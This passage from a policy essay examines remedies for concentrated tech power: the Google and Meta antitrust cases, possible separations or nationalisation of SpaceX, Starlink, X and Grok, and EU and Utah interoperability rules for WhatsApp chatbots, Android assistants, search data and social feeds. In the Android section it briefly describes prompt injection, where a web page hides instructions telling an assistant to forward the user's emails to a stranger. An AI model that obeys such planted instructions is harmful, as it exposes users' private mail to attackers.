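A court can also order a separation after finding that a company broke antitrust law. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its browser, Chrome. He refused in September 2025, saying the government had "overreached" because Google hadn't used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints.

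Mehta instead banned exclusive contracts for six years. Google may still pay to be the default, but it can't pay a phone maker to shut out competitors. It must also share some of its search index and data about users' searches with qualified competitors, and sell them search results for a time.

These remedies also cover AI products, because Mehta thought chatbots had become the most likely challengers to Google's search engine. The ban on exclusive contracts applies to the Gemini app, and an AI developer may qualify for the data Google must share. But Mehta rejected a proposal to let publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI models and answers, so Google kept its leverage over publishers. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states in the case appealed the next month.

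Another judge ruled in November 2025 that Meta could keep Instagram and WhatsApp, because the Federal Trade Commission hadn't shown that Meta still had a monopoly. X has far fewer users than Meta's apps, so it would have an easier defence against a similar case.

### Where to cut SpaceX

Each possible cut would deal with a different risk.

| Separation | Risk it could reduce | Risk it would leave |
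|---|---|---|
| Grok from X | The same slant in the feed and the chatbot, and errors that circulate between them | A slant in either one alone |
| Starlink from X and Grok | Use of the network as leverage for the platform, and fines on Starlink over X | The same slant in the feed and the chatbot |
| Rockets from Starlink | Dependence of competing satellite networks on SpaceX | Every risk from owning the three layers together |

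Separating Grok from X has the strongest case on public-knowledge grounds. People who check a post with Grok would get a second opinion from a company with no interest in defending the feed. Nobody has measured how often Grok and X share a slant, so the benefit could be small. An order would also have to ban exclusive contracts between them, or the new owners could recreate the link by agreement, as Western Union and the Associated Press did.

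Separating Starlink would protect its customers from disputes like the one in Brazil, though courts would lose some leverage over Musk. Separation wouldn't have prevented the speed limit in Ukraine.

Antitrust law offers a weak basis for either separation. The Clayton Act lets the government challenge a merger between companies that don't compete, even after it has closed, but the government would have to show that the merger may substantially lessen competition. It could argue that X denies its posts to Grok's competitors, since in 2025 X barred outside developers from using them to train AI models. But Grok's small market share would make serious harm hard to prove. SpaceX could also reply that the 2026 merger removed no independent competitor from the market, because Musk already controlled all the companies.

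The Sherman Act's ban on monopolisation is a better fit for rockets. Denning (2026) points out in *Is Musk Too Big to Foil?* that nobody has charged Musk with being a monopolist, although he boasts that SpaceX launches almost 90% of the mass sent to orbit. Denning thinks regulators appointed after the 2028 election might require open access to SpaceX's rockets at published prices, or seek to separate businesses such as telephony or AI computing.

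The FCC licenses Starlink, so it could try the route it took in 1941 and 1975 and adopt a rule that no large satellite internet provider may own a major social platform or AI model. But judges no longer defer to agencies on unclear laws, and they might decide that the Communications Act doesn't give the FCC that power. A new act of Congress would be more secure, provided that it applied to every company in the same position. A court could strike down a law that applied to only one company, as happened in Murdoch's case.

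### If Musk controlled both halves

In an ordinary spin-off, a company gives its shareholders stock in the new business in proportion to what they already own. If SpaceX spun off X with the same two classes of shares, Musk would have about 82% of the votes in both companies. Separate accounts would make it easier to see whether one was subsidising the other, and X's outside shareholders could object to a bad deal with Grok, but Musk could still control both products.

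Giving each share one vote wouldn't necessarily solve this, because Musk would then have about 46% of the votes. He would win even if every other voter opposed him, as long as fewer than 85% of the other shares were voted (46 divided by 54 is 0.85). To change control, a separation would have to make him sell shares. Under a limit like the one in the TikTok law, he would have to give up more than half of his stake in one of the companies, and the two companies couldn't cooperate on the recommender.

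Even a limit of 20% might not be enough. Musk has only about a fifth of the votes at Tesla, his car company, but he is its chief executive, and Berkowitz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, describes him as controlling both Tesla and SpaceX.

The failed merger between them also suggests that outside shareholders can make some difference. In October 2026 Musk called a merger "a good idea", and committees of independent directors negotiated for each side. On December 7 the companies announced that they had ended the talks because they couldn't agree on the price and other terms. Berkowitz says a merger would require persuading holders of 40% of Tesla's shares, about half of those Musk doesn't own. Berkowitz also warns that the announcement may be a negotiating tactic.

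Regulators had been preparing to examine the deal. A former Justice Department official told Semafor that the antitrust risk was real (Gold, 2026, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*). The concern was that SpaceX might reserve Starlink or other technology for Tesla's cars. The European Union and China would probably have reviewed the merger too (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance*). In Texas, where both companies are based, the incoming attorney general promised "tremendous scrutiny", possibly under a 1983 state law (Ehsan, 2026, *Texas’ Next Attorney General Vows “Tremendous Scrutiny” of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger*).

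None of these concerns was about public knowledge. A merger would have put Grok and the cars that carry it under one company, but Musk already runs both. It would have had more effect on the money and political influence behind X and Starlink.

### Whether the government should own Starlink

The October speed limit in Ukraine led some critics to propose nationalising Starlink. Keith (2026) reported on October 29, in *Debate About Nationalizing Starlink Beginning to Bubble Up, From Left and Right*, that supporters ranged from the progressive economist Robert Reich to conservative opponents of Trump. They argued that Musk had too much control over infrastructure that national security depends on. Reich wants a future Democratic administration to nationalise both SpaceX and Starlink. Musk called the idea "stealing companies", according to Maloney (2026) in *Taking a Stand Against Musk*.

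A government takeover of Starlink wouldn't legally be theft, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation. But the price would be enormous, since Starlink is the most profitable part of SpaceX, which investors valued at about $1.79 trillion in early December 2026. Congress would also have to pass a law, and Trump has promised to protect Musk.

Hartmann (2026) argues in *Is It Time to Nationalize Starlink or Even SpaceX?* that the United States has taken over private companies before and knows how to do it. The government ran the country's telephone and telegraph networks for a year from the summer of 1918, during and just after the First World War. Rates rose, and Congress returned the networks to their owners.

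Nationalisation would transfer Musk's power over Starlink to the president. That would be a poor remedy for the speed limit if Reuters' sources are right that the order came from inside the White House. A government that owned the network could also cut off a critical newsroom abroad without having to persuade a private company. Courts and Congress might restrain the government better than SpaceX's shareholders can restrain Musk, but people in Ukraine or Iran would have no vote in either case.

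In 1962 Congress reached a compromise for an earlier satellite network by creating Comsat, a private company that handled international satellite communications for the United States. Telephone and telegraph companies could own up to half of it, no other shareholder could hold more than 10%, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. The arrangement lasted until 2000, when Congress lifted the limits and Lockheed Martin bought the company. If Starlink became a separate company with the same 10% limit, Musk would have to sell more than three quarters of his stake in it.

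## Interoperability mandates: the EU's rules and the dispute over AI assistants in WhatsApp

An interoperability mandate legally requires a company to let rivals' services connect to or work with its own. Under such a mandate, SpaceX could keep Starlink, X and Grok, and no official would have to judge whether a feed or an answer was neutral. People could use a competitor for one service without giving up the rest. Telephone customers already have a version of this, since they can change company, keep their number and call people on any network.

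The term "interoperability mandate" covers several different duties. Marta, a hypothetical user in Lisbon, has an Android phone, and her father uses only WhatsApp.

Data portability lets Marta take her data when she leaves a service. She asks X for a file of her posts and the accounts she follows, then uploads it to a competitor. But her followers stay on X, so she may have no audience on the new service.

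Connecting rival services solves that problem. She installs a small messaging app, enters her father's phone number and writes to him. The message appears in his WhatsApp, where he answers it.

Access to a platform's functions lets a competitor's service work inside a product that people already use. For example, an Android user could hold down the home button to open a chatbot from a company other than Google and have it find her flight number in her email, without replacing Google's operating system.

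The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes versions of all three duties on gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the European Commission has designated. A company normally qualifies if it is worth at least €75 billion and runs a listed type of service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The duties have applied to the first gatekeepers since March 2024, and breaches can lead to large fines. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that €460 million of the total was for favouring Google's own services in search results.

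### How an encrypted message crosses between services

The DMA requires WhatsApp and Messenger, both owned by Meta, to exchange messages with competitors that ask, and to keep those messages as secure as before. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Meta's design keeps that protection when the two people use different companies:

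1. Marta's app asks Meta's server for her father's public keys, which let the app lock a message so that only his phone can open it.
2. The app locks the message on her phone.
3. The app's own server passes the locked message to Meta's server, with proof that it came from her.
4. Meta's server delivers the message, and her father's phone unlocks it.

Both companies learn that Marta and her father are in touch, even if neither reads their messages. Meta also can't check what Marta's app does with her father's replies after it decrypts them. If the app doesn't protect them, he loses privacy because of the app she chose. Signal and Threema, two messaging services known for strong privacy, declined to connect to WhatsApp over concerns like these.

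The first apps to connect, in November 2025, were the little-known BirdyChat and Haiket. No usage figures are public, but probably very few people use the connection. Marta's father has to turn the feature on, and Marta needs a reason to install an app that almost none of her friends have. Support for calls between services doesn't become compulsory until September 2027.

### Meta's ban on other companies' chatbots

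The messaging interoperability duty covers only communication between people, so it doesn't extend to chatbots. When Meta shut competing AI models out of WhatsApp, regulators turned to ordinary competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position.

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, describes in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) how WhatsApp users could previously write to ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke much as they would write to a friend. The assistants used the WhatsApp for Business API, which airlines use to send boarding passes. In October 2025 Meta changed the API's terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants, and from January 15, 2026, Meta AI was the only one left on WhatsApp.

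Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes how the authority widened that case to cover the new terms and imposed a temporary order in December 2025. The Commission opened its own investigation that month and later absorbed the Italian one, according to European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach*.

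On March 4, after the Commission had warned that it might intervene, Meta tried to settle the matter by letting the chatbots back in for a fee. In May it offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission decided that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and on June 9 it gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

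Ribera didn't say how high the fee was, but even a low one could become expensive for a chatbot developer. At one cent a reply, a user who receives 30 replies a day would cost the developer €9 a month, and most people use chatbots for free. At the same rate, an airline that sends that person four messages a year would pay four cents.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that it would give OpenAI and other very large companies a paid product for free, according to Chan (2026) in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. The complaint has some merit, because chatbots generate a lot of traffic and OpenAI can afford to pay. But WhatsApp already let ordinary businesses reply for free to customers who had written first, which is mostly what a chatbot does. The full decision also rejected Meta's arguments that the chatbots didn't need WhatsApp and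 that technical strain justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order, but a court can suspend it, as happened in 2001 in a case about pharmaceutical sales data. The appeal and the main investigation were both still undecided in early December 2026. The order applies only in Europe and lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

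### Why the chatbot inside a messaging app matters

About a fifth of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey used WhatsApp for news weekly, more than used X. Much of that news arrives in forwarded messages. Because the messages are encrypted, nobody outside the chat can add a correction, so recipients must check the news themselves.

Someone who receives a voice message claiming that the town's water is poisoned can forward it in two taps to a chatbot among their WhatsApp contacts. If Meta AI is the only chatbot there, most people who bother to check will probably ask Meta AI. Getting a second opinion outside WhatsApp takes more effort, and in some countries it also costs money, because cheap phone plans include unlimited WhatsApp but little other data. Meta can decide which AI is easiest to reach when people wonder whether a message is true, even though it can't read private messages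 and doesn't rank them as X ranks posts.

People can also open another chatbot's own app. ChatGPT was already popular enough not to depend on WhatsApp, but a small assistant that people know only as a WhatsApp contact might not survive without it. Nobody has measured how many users moved to Meta AI after January 15.

Research on search engines suggests that convenience matters a great deal and that offering a choice may not be enough. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports an experiment with desktop users. Making Google's users choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. Of the people who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, a third preferred to keep it. Many users apparently stay with Google because it is the default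 and they have never properly tried anything else.

The Commission's order restores competing AI assistants to WhatsApp but leaves Meta AI built into the app. If chatbots work like search engines, being built in is worth more than the right to be found in the contact list.

### Competing assistants on Android phones

In July 2026 the Commission used the DMA itself to open up a much larger platform, Google's Android, which runs on the phones of about 60% of mobile users in the EU. Google's assistant, Gemini, can wake at a spoken command while the screen is off, read what is on the screen and operate other apps. Competing assistants mostly can't do these things, however good their models are.

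A binding decision now requires Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI assistants, free of charge and on every manufacturer's phones. The guide to AI services in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives the example of ordering a takeaway meal. The user asks for "the usual", and the assistant opens the restaurant app in a hidden window, picks the dish and fills in the address. Users decide which assistants may do this. Most of the features must be available by August 1, 2027, and a year later phones must be able to listen for several assistants' names at once.

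The features that let an assistant order dinner could also change how people get news. An assistant that reads the screen can offer background on an article before the reader asks for it. Its maker could therefore gain a larger attention share than the maker of a chatbot that waits for questions. Without the decision, that maker would be Google on most European phones.

*Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep access could be disastrous for security. The danger is real, because a web page can contain hidden instructions to forward the user's emails to a stranger, and some assistants will follow such instructions. Gemini has the same kind of weakness, but every additional assistant with access to a phone's apps gives attackers another target.

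The Commission responded by letting Google require certification for the five most sensitive features, including control of other apps. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that these are the features a competitor needs most. Google will run the certification, approve any outside body that shares the work and choose who hears appeals. It can also suspend a certified assistant that it believes is harming users. One condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for a regulator to check than whether a connection works.

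In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper may not choose which companies benefit. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission probably made an exception because AI assistants are riskier than headphones or watches. That is a sensible reason to require certification but a weak reason to let Google do it, because Google's own assistant competes with those it would be judging.

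A gatekeeper can also respond to such rules by holding features back. Apple has kept iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a computer, out of the EU and blamed the DMA. When Google adds functions to any of the 11 features, it has to give them to competitors at the same time as its own services, so it might decide some aren't worth launching in Europe.

### Sharing what Google learns from searches

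The second decision of July 2026 makes clear that chatbots which search the web qualify for the search data that the DMA requires Google to share with other search engines. Google has handled more than 90% of Europe's searches for decades, and every click helps it learn which results people find useful. An American court has also ordered Google to share some of its search data.

Google's earlier offer of search data attracted no meaningful interest. The guide to search data in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that the offer excluded chatbots and removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Competitors need the most help with these queries, because any search engine can learn what people want when they type a common one such as "weather".

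Under the new method, Google removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, and separates each query from the same person's other queries. It then deletes queries with rare terms, such as most full names and street addresses. Finally, it makes the remaining details vaguer until at least 1,000 users share the same combination of location, device type and language, or else deletes the query. For 95% of users, at least 29,000 people will share that combination. Companies that receive the data must pass yearly audits and may not use it to train general-purpose AI models.

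Google says people's searches could still be exposed (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). In 2006, the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 customers with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified a woman in Georgia by reading all the searches under her number. Separating the queries should prevent people from being identified this way, though somebody may find another method.

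Critics also argue that the rule will weaken innovation. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* (2026) calls it a "huge free riding problem", because competitors would receive data almost as fresh as Google's own without having built a popular search engine. ITIF is a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies. The final rules limit free riding by giving each company the data for at most five years and barring it from systematically copying Google's results. But they also base the price mainly on Google's cost of sharing the data, after the Commission rejected Google's request to base it on the data's value, according to PPC Land.

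Sharing the data will probably have a modest effect on what people know. The data will be at least seven days old, so a competitor can't use it to learn what people are asking on the day of an attack or an election. Allcott and colleagues also estimated that sharing Google's data with Microsoft would have little effect on market shares.

Google challenged both decisions in the General Court in September, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU orders to open android and search data to rivals* (2026). Google must start sharing the data in January 2027 unless a court intervenes.

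### Letting users choose who ranks their feed

None of these measures changes how a social platform orders posts. A group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed middleware for that purpose in 2020. The platform would keep its posts and users, but each user could choose an outside company or charity, such as a newspaper, a university or a church, to rank and filter what they see. The government wouldn't have to define neutrality, and the platform's owner would no longer control the feeds of users who switched.

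Twitter once had a few services like this. Independent apps showed posts in chronological order, and a tool called Block Party filtered out harassment. In January 2023, under Musk, the company banned the independent apps. Block Party suspended its Twitter service that May after the company raised the price of access. An owner who opens a platform voluntarily can close it again, which is the best argument for making access a legal duty.

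Bluesky, a social platform that began as a Twitter project in 2019, shows how middleware can work at scale. It runs on an open protocol, a public set of rules for exchanging posts between apps and servers. Anyone can write a program that selects posts for a feed, for example only those by climate scientists. When a user opens that feed, Bluesky gets an ordered list of post identifiers from the program, then fetches the posts and displays them.

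Users had built tens of thousands of these feeds by 2024. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf et al., 2024) found that a single outside service hosted most of them, so middleware can become concentrated too. The number of feeds doesn't show how many people have stopped using Bluesky's own feeds.

Data from X are better evidence of how many people change their feed when they can. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, only about a quarter of the active users had been using the chronological feed, although it was one tap away. Choosing among thousands of strangers' feeds takes more effort, so fewer people would probably do it. Those who did might be the people who already distrusted the default, while those who depend on X for most of their news might keep it.

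Middleware gives users control over the feed instead of the owner. Even if only a quarter of users adopted it, they would be a useful check, because they would see stories that the owner's ranking had buried and could tell others. But some would choose feeds that favor their own side.

Privacy is easier to protect on Bluesky than on most platforms because its posts are public. A service that ranked someone's Facebook feed would have to read their friends' private posts, and the friends may never have agreed to that. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained information on up to 87 million people through this kind of access, after about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality quiz that could also collect data about their friends.

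Bluesky's protocol also lets people move to another company's server and keep their followers, which X doesn't allow. Nearly all users have stayed on Bluesky's own servers. The option still mattered in August 2025, when Bluesky blocked its app in Mississippi because of a state age-verification law. The block didn't cover other companies' apps that use the same protocol, so those companies could decide for themselves whether to block access there.

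### Utah's attempt to open social platforms

Utah has tried to make that freedom to move a legal right. Its Digital Choice Act, signed in March 2025, requires social media companies to let people transfer their posts and connections to another service, and to stay connected to that service through an open protocol. Someone in Utah could leave X for a competitor, have X send their data there and still receive updates from people who stayed.

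The law took effect on July 1, 2026, so there has been little time to judge how well it works. It could also face the same legal objections as other state social media laws. In 2024, a federal judge blocked Utah's rules on children's accounts, finding that they probably violated the First Amendment. A duty to transfer data should be easier to defend because it doesn't depend on what anyone says.

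Even if it works perfectly, Utah's law won't let people replace X's ranking of posts while they stay on X. It makes leaving easier, which helps most when people have a good alternative.

### What X would have to open

The DMA doesn't bind X because the Commission decided in October 2024 that X was not a gatekeeper. X met the size thresholds, but the Commission found that it wasn't an important gateway for businesses to reach customers. A platform can strongly influence public debate even if it matters little to businesses, so the test misses much of what makes X influential. EU data protection law gives X's users a right to a copy of their data, and the Digital Services Act entitles them to a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but neither law requires X to accept another company's ranking.

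If lawmakers extended the duties to X, it might have to exchange posts with Bluesky and other networks and let outside services rank the feed. A narrower duty would deal more directly with the risk of one owner controlling both X and Grok. It would require X to let any qualified AI developer's chatbot read public posts and reply to them on the same terms as Grok. Readers who doubted a post could then ask a model that Musk doesn't control, without leaving the page. For readers who did so, this would reduce *r*, the correlation between the feed's slant and the chatbot's, without requiring the sale of X or Grok.

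X could undermine this rule without openly breaking it. It could put a Grok button under every post, but make users type a competitor's name to summon it and rank the competitor's answers low. The rule would have to cover placement as well as access. It would also need limits on automated replies, or spammers would claim to be fact-checkers.

### Grok and Starlink

An interoperability mandate would have less to open up in Grok. The DMA's list of services includes search engines and virtual assistants but has no separate category for chatbots, and the Commission hasn't designated Grok under any category on the list. A portability duty could let people take their past conversations and preferences to another chatbot. This would make leaving easier, especially for someone who has told Grok a lot about their work or health, but it wouldn't change what Grok tells the people who stay.

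Grok may gain from the mandates on other companies. The Android decision would let it wake by voice and read the screen on Android phones, abilities now mostly limited to Gemini. SpaceX might also qualify for Google's search data, if Grok's search service has enough European users and passes the audit. This is probably an improvement for public knowledge, because a phone with both Gemini and Grok has models from two owners. But it also extends the reach of SpaceX, which has no matching duty to open X.

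Starlink isn't covered either, because the DMA's list leaves out internet access. It is already interoperable in one important way: its customers can visit any website and write to people on any other network. But its dishes work only with SpaceX's satellites, so a customer whose dish is cut off can't switch it to a competitor's.

A law could require satellite dishes to work with several networks, as unlocked phones do. Such dishes would be difficult to engineer and more expensive, because the networks use different signals and some use different frequencies. They would also be of little use until Starlink's competitors have enough capacity. But they could offer protection that a choice of chatbots can't, since a newsroom near the front in Ukraine could switch to OneWeb within minutes of losing Starlink.

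Phones are a more promising place to start. Starlink Mobile already connects to ordinary handsets through local operators, so an operator could sign up a second satellite company as a backup. Regulators could forbid exclusive contracts that prevent this. That would be easier now, while satellites are only an extra for most phone users, than after people depend on them.
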